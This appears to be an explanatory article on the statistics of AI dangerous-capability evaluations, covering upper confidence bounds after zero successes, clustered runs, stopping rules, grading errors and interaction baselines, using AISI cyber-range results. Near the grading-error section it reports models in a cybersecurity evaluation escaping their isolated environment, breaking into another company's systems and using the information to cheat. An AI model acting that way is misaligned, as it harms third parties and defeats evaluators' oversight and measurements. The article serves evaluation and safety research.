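# What can be concluded when a dangerous combination of AI capabilities rarely or never succeeds in tests

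## What is a joint success, and why is it rare?

AI developers and a few government institutes test models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, which is called dangerous-capability evaluation. Many of these tests cover one skill at a time, but some harmful tasks require several capabilities in the same attempt, and evaluators have begun to test for those too. A joint success is an attempt that must use all the required capabilities and reaches the final goal. A round of testing often produces only a few joint successes, or none, and someone then has to decide what to conclude from that number.

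Computer security offers a clear example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve a hidden string. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had ever completed it, though the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, got through 16 steps on average.

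### Runs, rates and bounds

A run is one complete attempt at a task by an AI system, scored as a success or failure. The set-up is everything the evaluators fix beforehand: the version of the model, the software that gives it tools, the instructions, the environment, the computing budget and the grading. The success rate, written p, is the probability that one run succeeds under a stated set-up. It depends on the rest of the set-up as well as the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark, then 95% after staff fixed faults in the tasks and grading and switched to less restrictive agent software.

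Evaluators can't observe the true success rate p directly, so they estimate it from a count, such as three successes in ten runs. An upper confidence bound is a limit calculated from that count, by a method chosen so that the limit falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated experiments, commonly 5%. After zero successes in n runs, the 95% bound is about 3/n, so the 128 failed samples in an example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) don't rule out a true rate as high as 2.3%.

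That arithmetic is valid only if the runs are independent, meaning that once the task and set-up are fixed, the result of one run doesn't change the odds for another. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, says runs launched together can fail this condition because they share infrastructure or because the model's word choices are so predictable that the runs are nearly identical. Anthropic adds a case where several runs failed because of the same memory shortage, and one where a link between runs helped instead, because Claude gained an advantage by reading the code history left by previous runs. If ten runs fail for the same shared reason, they provide little more information than a single failure.

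### Two capabilities, four test conditions

Suppose a task needs capabilities A and B. For each one, the evaluators can either make the model exercise it or give the model the result. That makes four conditions.

| | B needed | B supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **A needed** | Joint condition: one run must exercise both | Single-capability condition for A |
| **A supplied** | Single-capability condition for B | Neither needed: a check on the task, tools and grading |

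The conditions match if nothing else differs between them. The top-left cell tends to have no successes. Failures in the bottom-right cell may instead mean that the test itself is faulty, because a run with nothing difficult left to do should succeed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a single-capability condition of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to measure execution (carrying out a plan) separately from planning and knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, told it at each turn which word to look up, and asked only for the running total, so a wrong total counts as a failure of execution.

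*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, formalizes the same idea. It defines a model's capability on a task X as $P(X=1 \mid do(A=a))$. This is a conditional probability, the chance that the model succeeds at X given the prerequisites A. The "do" means that evaluators set the prerequisites themselves instead of waiting for the model to get them right. When evaluators supply no prerequisites, the result is "natural capability", which for a two-capability task is the joint cell. When they supply correct ones, the result is "intrinsic capability", the cell where the model still needs only the later skill. The paper also measures performance when evaluators supply wrong prerequisites. The table has no cell for this case, but it bears on whether a run can still succeed after an early mistake.

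When a test covers only a combination of capabilities, a failure may not show which one the model lacks. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", is an example. It centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first could not complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. Runs that began with those sections already solved would have tested the industrial skill directly, but AISI's post reports none.

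### Chained and concurrent combinations

Capabilities can combine in a chain, where the output of one is the starting point for the next, as in "The Last Ones". That task has natural intermediate stages, so evaluators can measure how far a run got or start a run from a later stage.

In a concurrent combination, several capabilities must operate at once. If defenders were watching the same network, for example, the model would have to make progress while avoiding notice at every step. AISI's networks did not test this, because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute plans versions with live monitoring, which would add a concurrent demand to the chained one. Evaluators could still use the two-by-two layout, since they can switch the alarms off, but they would lose the step-by-step partial results. If an alarm ends a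 run at step three, evaluators learn little about how well the model would have managed steps four to 32.

Some cases fall between the two. Each step in the running-total task consists of a lookup followed by an addition, and Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at either operation alone than at both together. Logically, the two operations form a chain, but in the main experiments the models answered without written working, so evaluators had no intermediate result to score.

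### Multiplying the stages

If a task has n stages that must be passed in order, the probability of finishing it is the probability of passing the first stage, times the probability of passing the second given that the run passed the first, and so on through stage n. If each of these probabilities is r, the probability of finishing is $r^n$. With 32 stages, that is about 19% when r is 95% and about 3% when r is 90%.

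High success rates at each step can therefore produce a low joint rate, and small changes in the per-step rate produce large changes in the joint rate. Three successes in ten on "The Last Ones" would correspond to a rate of about 96.3% per step, and six in ten to about 98.4%. Sinha and colleagues use the same relation to calculate that success falls to a share $s$ after about $\ln s / \ln r$ steps, where $r$ is the per-step success rate. A model at 95% per step therefore falls to a 50% chance of success after about 14 steps, and a model at 99% after about 69.

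The formula $r^n$ assumes that one error ends the run and that the chance of passing a stage does not depend on how the earlier stages went. Real agents violate both assumptions, and the violations move the success rate away from $r^n$ in different directions.

Past errors can make later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted more wrong totals early in a conversation, models were less accurate at the hundredth turn. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current systems. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine older or smaller models on synthetic tasks. A curve of the form $r^n$ fitted best in 28 of 36 pairings of model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. This drop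 does not by itself prove that a run with no mistakes so far becomes more likely to fail as it continues, because the average includes runs that had already gone wrong.

The results for individual models are more informative. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of runs at eight steps but only 13% at sixteen, where $r^n$ would predict 76%. Another model's completion rate rose from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen, but a product of fixed stage rates can't rise as steps are added. Some of this variation is probably noise from small samples.

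Dependence between stages can also raise the joint rate well above the product of the stage rates. Suppose half of all runs find a good approach and pass every stage, while the other half pass each stage 80% of the time. Testing the stages separately would show an average pass rate of 90%, which multiplied over 32 stages gives about 3%, but the true joint rate is about 50%.

The stages may also differ in difficulty. The seven unfinished runs on "The Last Ones" completed roughly 18 steps on average, by AISI's rounded figures. If every step had the same success rate and any failure ended the run, they would have averaged about 12. Seven runs are weak evidence, but the gap would fit a few hard steps late in the chain better than an equal risk at every step.

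*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a related model that uses time instead of steps. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning a fixed risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion either, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve. These curves therefore do not show how risk changes within a single long task.

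### Why evaluators have few runs

Long tasks are expensive to test. AISI allowed each run on its networks up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so ten full runs would use a billion. It made between five and fifteen runs per model for most token budgets. People must grade the results that software cannot, and Anthropic describes human grading as slow, expensive and often dependent on experts. Complex test environments are also scarce, and AISI had two.

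Evaluators also have to restart their count of attempts whenever the set-up changes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. These results cannot simply be added to those from earlier runs. Meanwhile, the cheaper single-skill tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest narrow tasks every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit, but it finished "The Last Ones" in only three of ten attempts. Many more runs on the narrow tasks would have taught evaluators very little about the chained one.

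### What people conclude from a zero

People use a test with no joint successes to support at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model cannot do the task, that it rarely does it, that it will not do it in deployment, and that combining the capabilities does not add to the danger.

Safety arguments usually rely on the claim that a model is unable to do something dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says these evaluations are typically used to show that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the capabilities, so no safeguards are required. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) denies that evaluations can establish this, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, has gone far enough. Before inferring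 inability, it is worth checking whether the task itself is broken. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in 100 attempts out of 100, a broken task is more often the cause than an incapable agent, and recommends keeping a known solution that passes every grader. A genuine zero is more believable than this rule of thumb suggests when the task is hard by design, but a known solution still costs little compared with the runs. Even a sound zero applies only to the set-up tested, since the later checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" three times.

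It can be hard to tell whether a model rarely succeeds at a task or cannot do it at all. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. In one version, the model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, so it can still do nearly all the tasks, but not reliably. Four attempts may be too few to show whether a model can do a task. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries on average will fail all four about 92% of the time. Whether that success rate matters depends on how many tries an attacker can make.

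Whether a model will use an ability in deployment is a question of propensity, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats as something to assess separately. A model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them, as *FUSE* (2026) points out, so a score of zero made up of refusals doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Similarly, AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack, so the results are weak evidence of what it would do without such instructions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) expresses the probability of a harmful scenario as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. A directed test mainly helps estimate the first.

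A common worry is that a capability below the level of concern on its own may rise above it when combined with another, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about several moderate abilities in a suitable workflow. A test with no joint successes usually does not show that the combination adds nothing. If a model manages each of two capabilities in 10% of runs, multiplying those rates gives a joint rate of 1%, and ten joint runs will all fail about 90% of the time. If the combination triples that rate to 3%, all ten will still fail about 74% of the time.

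## What do zero or a few successes say about the success rate?

If the true success rate is 1%, ten runs will usually all fail, but even at a rate of 30% they will all fail about 3% of the time. Ten failures are therefore consistent with a wide range of success rates, and the upper confidence bound is the top of that range.

### The bound after zero successes

With n independent runs at success rate p, the probability that every run fails is $(1-p)^n$. This probability shrinks as p grows, so evaluators can find the rate at which it equals 5% and reject every higher rate. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the exact 95% bound:

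$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The rule of three approximates this formula. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. When p is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so p is about 3/n.

| Runs, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for small n. Richard Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, in a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. This is below the exact bound by less than 1% of the bound's value whenever n is above three.

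AISI made only a small number of runs on its networks, so the upper bound on the success rate stays high, at 45% after five straight failures and 18% after fifteen. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 straight failures to get the bound below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. Even a 1% success rate can matter if someone can try hundreds of times.

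The error bars in many AI papers are unreliable when a test produces few or no successes. They rely on the normal approximation, which calculates the margin of error from the observed success rate, so with no successes the margin is zero and the interval implies that the true rate is certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a better approximation. They consider the exact method too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary on average.

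The exact bound's extra caution is useful, though, when a safety claim rests on zero successes. After ten failures in ten runs, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is about 21%. If the true success rate were 22%, all ten runs would fail about 8% of the time, and the Wilson bound would then be too low. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, which the exact bound guarantees.

### One success, or a few

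When there are a few successes, the Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same reasoning to set both an upper and a lower limit on the success rate. The upper limit is the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing this many successes or fewer. The lower limit is the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing this many or more.

For one success in ten, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^{10} + 10p(1-p)^9 = 0.05$, which gives 39%. The lower limit solves $1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$, which gives 0.5%.

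| Successes | Limits with 10 runs | Limits with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 25.9% | 0 to 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% to 39.4% | 0.05% to 4.7% |
| 2 | 3.7% to 50.7% | 0.4% to 6.2% |
| 3 | 8.7% to 60.7% | 0.8% to 7.6% |

Each limit has a 5% chance of error, so the two limits together can miss the true rate in up to 10% of repeated experiments. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with any success rate from about 9% to 61%.

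One success in ten runs shows that the model can complete the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accordingly treats a completed task as conclusive evidence of a capability, and so as a lower limit on what the system can do. No number of failures can prove that a model is unable to complete a task, because a low enough success rate above zero could always explain them. But one success in ten gives only a rough idea of the success rate, which could be one in 200 or more than one in three.

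Kaur's calculations show that whether a model can produce harmful output and how often it does are very different questions. Suppose evaluators want to know whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, and they see one harmful output in 520 independent trials. That output proves the model can produce harm. The result also favours the lower rate, because seeing exactly one harmful output is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, where about five would be expected.

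A record with no harmful outputs would be about fourteen times as likely under the lower rate. If the two candidate rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower one, which is almost no evidence. A zero is more informative when the higher rate would have produced more successes.

### When the prior decides the answer

The 95% in a confidence bound describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use, not the probability that the true rate lies below a particular bound. To get that probability, an analyst needs a prior, a distribution describing what they believed about p before the runs. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the number of successes to produce an updated distribution, the posterior.

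For success rates, analysts usually choose a prior from the beta family. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k successes in n runs, so a and b act like counts of successes and failures from earlier runs. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Analysts use either one when they want the prior to have little influence.

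After ten failures and no successes, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the success rate is below 23.8%. The Jeffreys prior lowers that limit to 17.1%. After 100 failures, the limits are 2.9% and 1.9%, so more failures lower both limits but don't narrow the relative gap between them. A single success narrows it more. After one success in ten runs, the limits are 36% and 33%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude from this sensitivity that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. They recommend using real background knowledge, and illustrate this with a drug that radiologists inject to improve their images. The old version caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and the first 167 patients given a new version had none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times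 the old drug's rate. A prior centred on the old drug's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. Most of that reduction comes from experience with the old drug, because 167 patients are too few to establish such a low bound.

An AI evaluator could build a similar prior from the record of earlier models, but this would be riskier. For "The Last Ones", such a prior would have put the success rate near zero just before Mythos Preview completed it three times.

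The prior matters even more when the claim is that the model cannot do the task at all. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds between "cannot" and "can". If "can" means that every success rate is equally likely, ten failures raise the probability of "cannot" to about 92%. If "can" means a success rate of 1%, the same ten failures raise it only to about 53%. The two results differ only because the evaluator assumed different success rates for a capable model. This happens whenever the rates in dispute are so low that n runs would probably produce no successes even if the model can do the task.

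### Many runs on few tasks

A hundred failures are weaker evidence if they come from ten tasks that the evaluators ran ten times each than if they come from a hundred different tasks. Some tasks suit a model much better than others, so a second run on a task gives partly the same information as the first. Statisticians measure this overlap with the intra-task correlation ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks rather than between runs on the same task.

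Kaur divides the total number of runs by the "design effect", $1 + (m-1)\rho$, to get an effective number of runs, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. For ten tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The hundred runs then carry about as much information as 18 independent runs, so the upper bound on the success rate after zero successes rises from 3% to about 15%.

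Kaur cautions that using an effective number of runs in the exact formula is only a rough method, because the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. CDC's *Health, United States* uses a version of the Clopper–Pearson interval with effective sample sizes for national health surveys, and describes it as performing well for proportions near zero. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. With the correlation fixed at 0.5, that model gives an upper bound of about 10% for this example. The two methods give corrections of different sizes, but both bounds are at least three times the bound that ignores clustering.

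A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly 6.6% of the time. This case is the most similar to a rare joint success, so 0.5 may be somewhat pessimistic here, but a correlation of 0.30 would still put the rough bound near 11%.

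If every run on every task fails, evaluators can't estimate the correlation from those results, because there is no variation to divide between tasks and runs. The ten tasks might all have a success rate of 1%, or the wider set they came from might include a few tasks that the model solves half the time, none of which happened to be in the test. Evaluators need to take the correlation from other tests that produced some successes, or from an openly stated assumption.

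Engineers face the same problem when they test safety-critical software and see no failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independent tests can make the assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with some. This makes sense because near-identical tests would also tend to produce a record with no failures.

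Adding tasks helps much more than repeating the same ones. Under the design-effect formula, if runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, ten tasks provide at most 20 effective runs, however often evaluators repeat them. A hundred tasks run once each would provide 100 effective runs if the tasks were drawn independently from the set of interest.

The correction is only necessary if the claim covers tasks beyond those tested. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes the average success rate on a fixed benchmark, which more runs can measure to any desired precision, from the average over a wider population of tasks. In the example, the 3% bound still holds for the average rate on those ten tasks if the runs on each are independent, but not for "attacks on company networks" or any other category the tasks are meant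 to represent.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. The Claude 2 model card, as Kaur describes it, reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers also differ in what they count. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model had tried 30 times each. If a developer gives no denominator or rounding rule, a reported 0% may have been rounded down from a small number of successes.

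The same difficulty arises when a human expert tries to draw out a capability by adjusting each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial, because an independent trial would have to start over with a different operator or random seed and no information from the earlier attempts.

### Stopping rules and tests for absence

The exact bound also assumes that the evaluators chose the number of runs without looking at the results. Suppose they want to show that a rate is below 10% and plan 29 runs, since 29 failures with no successes are just enough to bring the bound under 10%. If the true rate is exactly 10%, there is a 4.7% chance that all 29 runs fail and they wrongly conclude that the rate is lower.

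Suppose instead that one run succeeds and the evaluators do 17 more. If the extra runs all fail, the total is one success in 46 runs, which also gives an upper bound just under 10%, so they announce the same conclusion. Allowing this second chance raises the probability of a wrong conclusion to 7.2%, and further extensions would raise it again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that evaluators who choose the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing responses need to recalculate the error rate for the whole procedure.

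Restarting the test has a similar effect. Suppose evaluators change a minor setting and start a new batch after every success, then report only the first batch of ten attempts that all fail. A model with a 30% success rate will produce such a batch within the first five batches about 13% of the time. The reported upper bound of 26% would then be below the model's true rate.

A stopping rule fixed in advance causes no such problem if the calculation accounts for it. If evaluators had planned to continue until the first success, and it came on the tenth run, the upper limit would be 28%, instead of the 39% for a plan of exactly ten runs. A Bayesian with a fixed prior would reach the same posterior under either plan, but a report that hides earlier batches would mislead the Bayesian too.

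*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, turns these ideas into a formal test. The evaluator first chooses a safety threshold $p_0$, then tests whether k successes in n independent runs justify concluding that the true rate is below it. The test is one-sided because only a rate at or above the threshold would make the conclusion wrong. With no successes, the calculation is the same as for the exact bound. For example, 299 failures are enough for a threshold of 1%, while ten are enough only for thresholds of 25.9% or higher.

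The paper also derives power curves, which show how often a test concludes that the success rate is below the threshold when it really is. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, a plan of 299 runs that allows no successes will be inconclusive about 26% of the time, because at least one run will succeed. At the same true rate, a plan of 473 runs that allows one success will be inconclusive only about 8% of the time.

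Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's procedure checks the evidence after every run. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results so far are under two success rates, one at the threshold and one safely below it. Each failure moves the ratio a little towards the lower rate, and each success moves it sharply back. Testing stops when the ratio reaches a limit set in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

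Whether sequential testing saves runs depends on the plan it is compared with. For success rates of 1% and 0.1%, with error rates of 5% and 10%, the standard version of the test would stop after about 320 straight failures. That is a third fewer than the 473-run plan, but more than the 299-run plan. No fixed rule with a 5% error limit can declare the rate below 1% after fewer than 299 straight failures, because a model with a 1% success rate would produce that shorter streak more than 5% of the time. Ten or twenty expensive runs are therefore too few even with sequential testing.

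The paper includes corrections for the number of tests when an evaluation covers several capabilities. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error equally among the tests. With five capabilities, each test would be allowed a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, and the number of consecutive failures needed to conclude that a success rate is below 1% would rise from 299 to 459.

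The paper applied its methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials for adequate statistical power at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The models may still have lacked these capabilities, but the evidence was too weak to support conclusions that strong.

### When grading errors outnumber successes

So far the counts have been correct, but graders make mistakes, and a small error rate can overwhelm a rare event. If a grader wrongly passes a share f of failed runs and misses a share g of successful ones, the rate of recorded successes is:

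$$p(1-g) + (1-p)f$$

A recorded success shows that a model can do a task only after someone has verified it, because a grader can pass a failed run by mistake. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures but misses no successes. The recorded rate is then about 1.1%, and roughly ten of every eleven recorded successes are false. With the same grader, a model that can never do the task would have a 10% chance of at least one recorded success in ten runs, and a 63% chance in a hundred.

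Winkler and colleagues faced this problem in newborn screening. After about 13,000 correct negatives, an experimental test for genetic metabolic disorders gave its first positive result, for a disorder that affects roughly one baby in 250,000. The test had no recorded false positives, so the naive estimate of its false-positive rate was zero, which would have made the diagnosis certain. Using expert knowledge about the test, they instead estimated a false-positive rate of one in 14,000, which gave the baby only a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. The rule of three's upper bound on the false-positive rate would have reduced that chance to under 2%. Assuming a higher false-positive rate lowers the estimated chance that a positive result is correct, so a cautious upper bound on the error rate can understate the danger.

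An AI agent can also produce a false success by bypassing the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, broke into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. Counting such a solution as a success would misstate the skill being tested, although the break-in was evidence of a serious capability.

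When a grader records zero successes, none of them can be false, but it may have missed real ones. If the grader misses half of all real successes, the upper bound on the true rate after zero recorded successes in 100 runs is about 6% instead of 3%. Evaluators can estimate the miss rate by giving the grader runs that they know succeeded, including some that reached the goal in unusual ways.

Asking the same AI grader again is a poor check because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 in the errors of repeated ratings by the same model, so ten ratings were worth only one to two independent ones. When joint successes are rare, people can check every recorded success by hand with little effort. Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with many more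 failures. Evaluators would have to check a random sample of the recorded failures, or start with the runs that got furthest.

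## Can so few successes show whether the combination itself matters?

To learn whether combining the capabilities makes a difference, evaluators need more than an upper bound on the joint success rate. They need to predict the joint rate from the success rates of the separate capabilities, then make enough joint runs to tell whether the true rate differs from the prediction. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. The rule used to make the prediction is called the baseline, and three baselines are in common use.

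### Additive, multiplicative and log-odds baselines

In the four test conditions, let $p_A$ be the success rate when a run needs only capability A, $p_B$ the rate when it needs only capability B, $p_0$ the rate when it needs neither, and $p_{AB}$ the joint rate, when it needs both. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) defines interaction in three ways for trials of two treatments, and the same definitions work here. The table applies them to a case where $p_A$ is 30%, $p_B$ is 20% and $p_0$ is 95%. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

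| Baseline | No interaction means | Predicted joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_0$ | −45%, which is impossible |
| Multiplicative | $p_{AB} = p_A \times p_B / p_0$ | 6.3% |
| Log-odds | $\text{odds}_{AB} = \text{odds}_A \times \text{odds}_B / \text{odds}_0$ | 0.6% |

Under the additive baseline, each capability that a run needs lowers the success rate by a fixed number of percentage points. Needing A lowers it by 65 points and needing B by 75, so needing both would lower it by 140, which puts the predicted rate below zero. Under the multiplicative baseline, each requirement leaves a fixed share of the successes, 32% for A and 21% for B. Under the log-odds baseline, each requirement divides the odds of success by a fixed factor.

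If the true joint rate is 3%, an analyst who multiplies would find the combination harder than its parts, because 3% is half the prediction, while one who uses log-odds would find it easier, because 3% is about five times the prediction. Neither has made an error. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. A claim that capabilities interact therefore means little unless the analyst states the baseline.

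Multiplication is the natural choice for a chained task, because only a share of the runs that reach each stage continue to the next. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, gives the same reason for preferring it when a theory involves sequential stages. It also notes that public-health researchers generally prefer the additive scale, which measures how many extra cases occur. Differences in rates are similarly useful for deciding how much additional harm a combination could cause. Analysts often adopt the log-odds baseline without meaning to, because it is built into logistic regression, the standard method for success-or-failure data.

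A success rate that matches a baseline doesn't show how the capabilities work together. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism, and the same caution applies to AI systems.

When success is rare in all four conditions, odds are nearly equal to probabilities, so the multiplicative and log-odds baselines almost coincide, but the additive baseline still differs. Suppose a model completes a task 1% of the time, one new tool alone raises this to 2%, and another alone raises it to 3%. With both tools, the additive baseline is 4% and the multiplicative baseline is 6%. A true rate of 5% would therefore be a positive interaction on the additive baseline and a negative one on the multiplicative baseline. Telling 4% from 6% with a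 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection would take roughly 700 runs with both tools, even if evaluators knew the other three rates exactly.

The choice of baseline matters much less when success is common and the separate effects are small. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five older OpenAI models on 164 programming problems while varying the required output format, the persona assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. For one combination, adding up the separate effects predicted that GPT-4o-mini would solve 85.4% of the problems, but it solved only 73.2%. The paper's figures imply predictions of about 86% under multiplication and 85% under log-odds, so the model solved fewer problems than predicted under all three baselines.

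The additive baseline also failed for o3-mini, another model in the same study. o3-mini solved 59.8% of problems with no added instructions, and adding the three separate effects, each 20 to 30 points, would push the prediction above 100%. Jadhav and colleagues left that model out of the interaction analysis. When joint successes are rare, an additive prediction can similarly fall below 0%.

### Twenty failures against a prediction of 6%

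Suppose runs always succeed when evaluators supply both capabilities, so $p_0$ is 100%. If the separate rates are 30% and 20%, multiplying them gives a predicted joint rate of 6%. The evaluators make 20 joint runs, and all fail.

If there is no interaction, the probability of this result is $0.94^{20}$, or 29%, so it is unsurprising. The exact upper bound on the joint rate is about 14%, so the result does not rule out a rate of 12%, twice the prediction. At that rate, 20 failures would occur about 8% of the time. The result is therefore 3.7 times as likely with no interaction as with a doubled rate, which is mild evidence against a doubling.

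Evaluators would need 49 straight failures to exclude a joint success rate of 6%, the multiplicative prediction, since $0.94^{49}$ is just under 5%. Even then, they would have shown only that the combination succeeds less often than the separate rates predict. The usual safety worry is that capabilities achieve more together than those rates suggest. On the multiplicative baseline, an unbroken series of failures can be evidence only against this.

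Twenty runs are also too few to detect a positive interaction reliably. If the true joint rate is the predicted 6%, three or more successes occur 11% of the time and four or more occur 3% of the time. Evaluators would therefore need at least four successes, an observed rate of 20%, to reject the prediction at the 5% level. If the true joint rate were 12%, they would see four or more successes only 21% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 125 joint runs.

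These calculations treat the 6% as known, but evaluators would normally have estimated the separate rates from small samples too. If 30% came from six successes in 20 runs and 20% came from four in 20, the exact limits are 14% to 51% for the first rate and 7% to 40% for the second. Multiplying the lower limits gives 1%, and multiplying the upper limits gives 20%. This range is too wide because the two rates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, but the prediction is still much less certain than a single figure of 6% suggests.

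Extra runs are most useful in the joint condition. With 20 runs in each of the three conditions and one or two joint successes, the ratio of the actual to the predicted joint success rate is uncertain by a factor of about eight in either direction, based on a rough large-sample formula. The joint condition contributes around 70% of the variance, so even unlimited runs in the single-capability conditions would only reduce that factor to nearly six.

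Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Walter and Belo note that trials of two treatments often have too few participants to detect interactions between them. In a review they cite of 44 such trials with success-or-failure outcomes, 82% were designed mainly to test two treatments with one group of patients, and only 18% were designed mainly to study interactions.

### A few joint successes against none

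Suppose a model completes a task in two of 20 runs when it can use both capabilities, and in none of another 20 when evaluators block one of them. These results are only weak evidence that having both capabilities made the difference.

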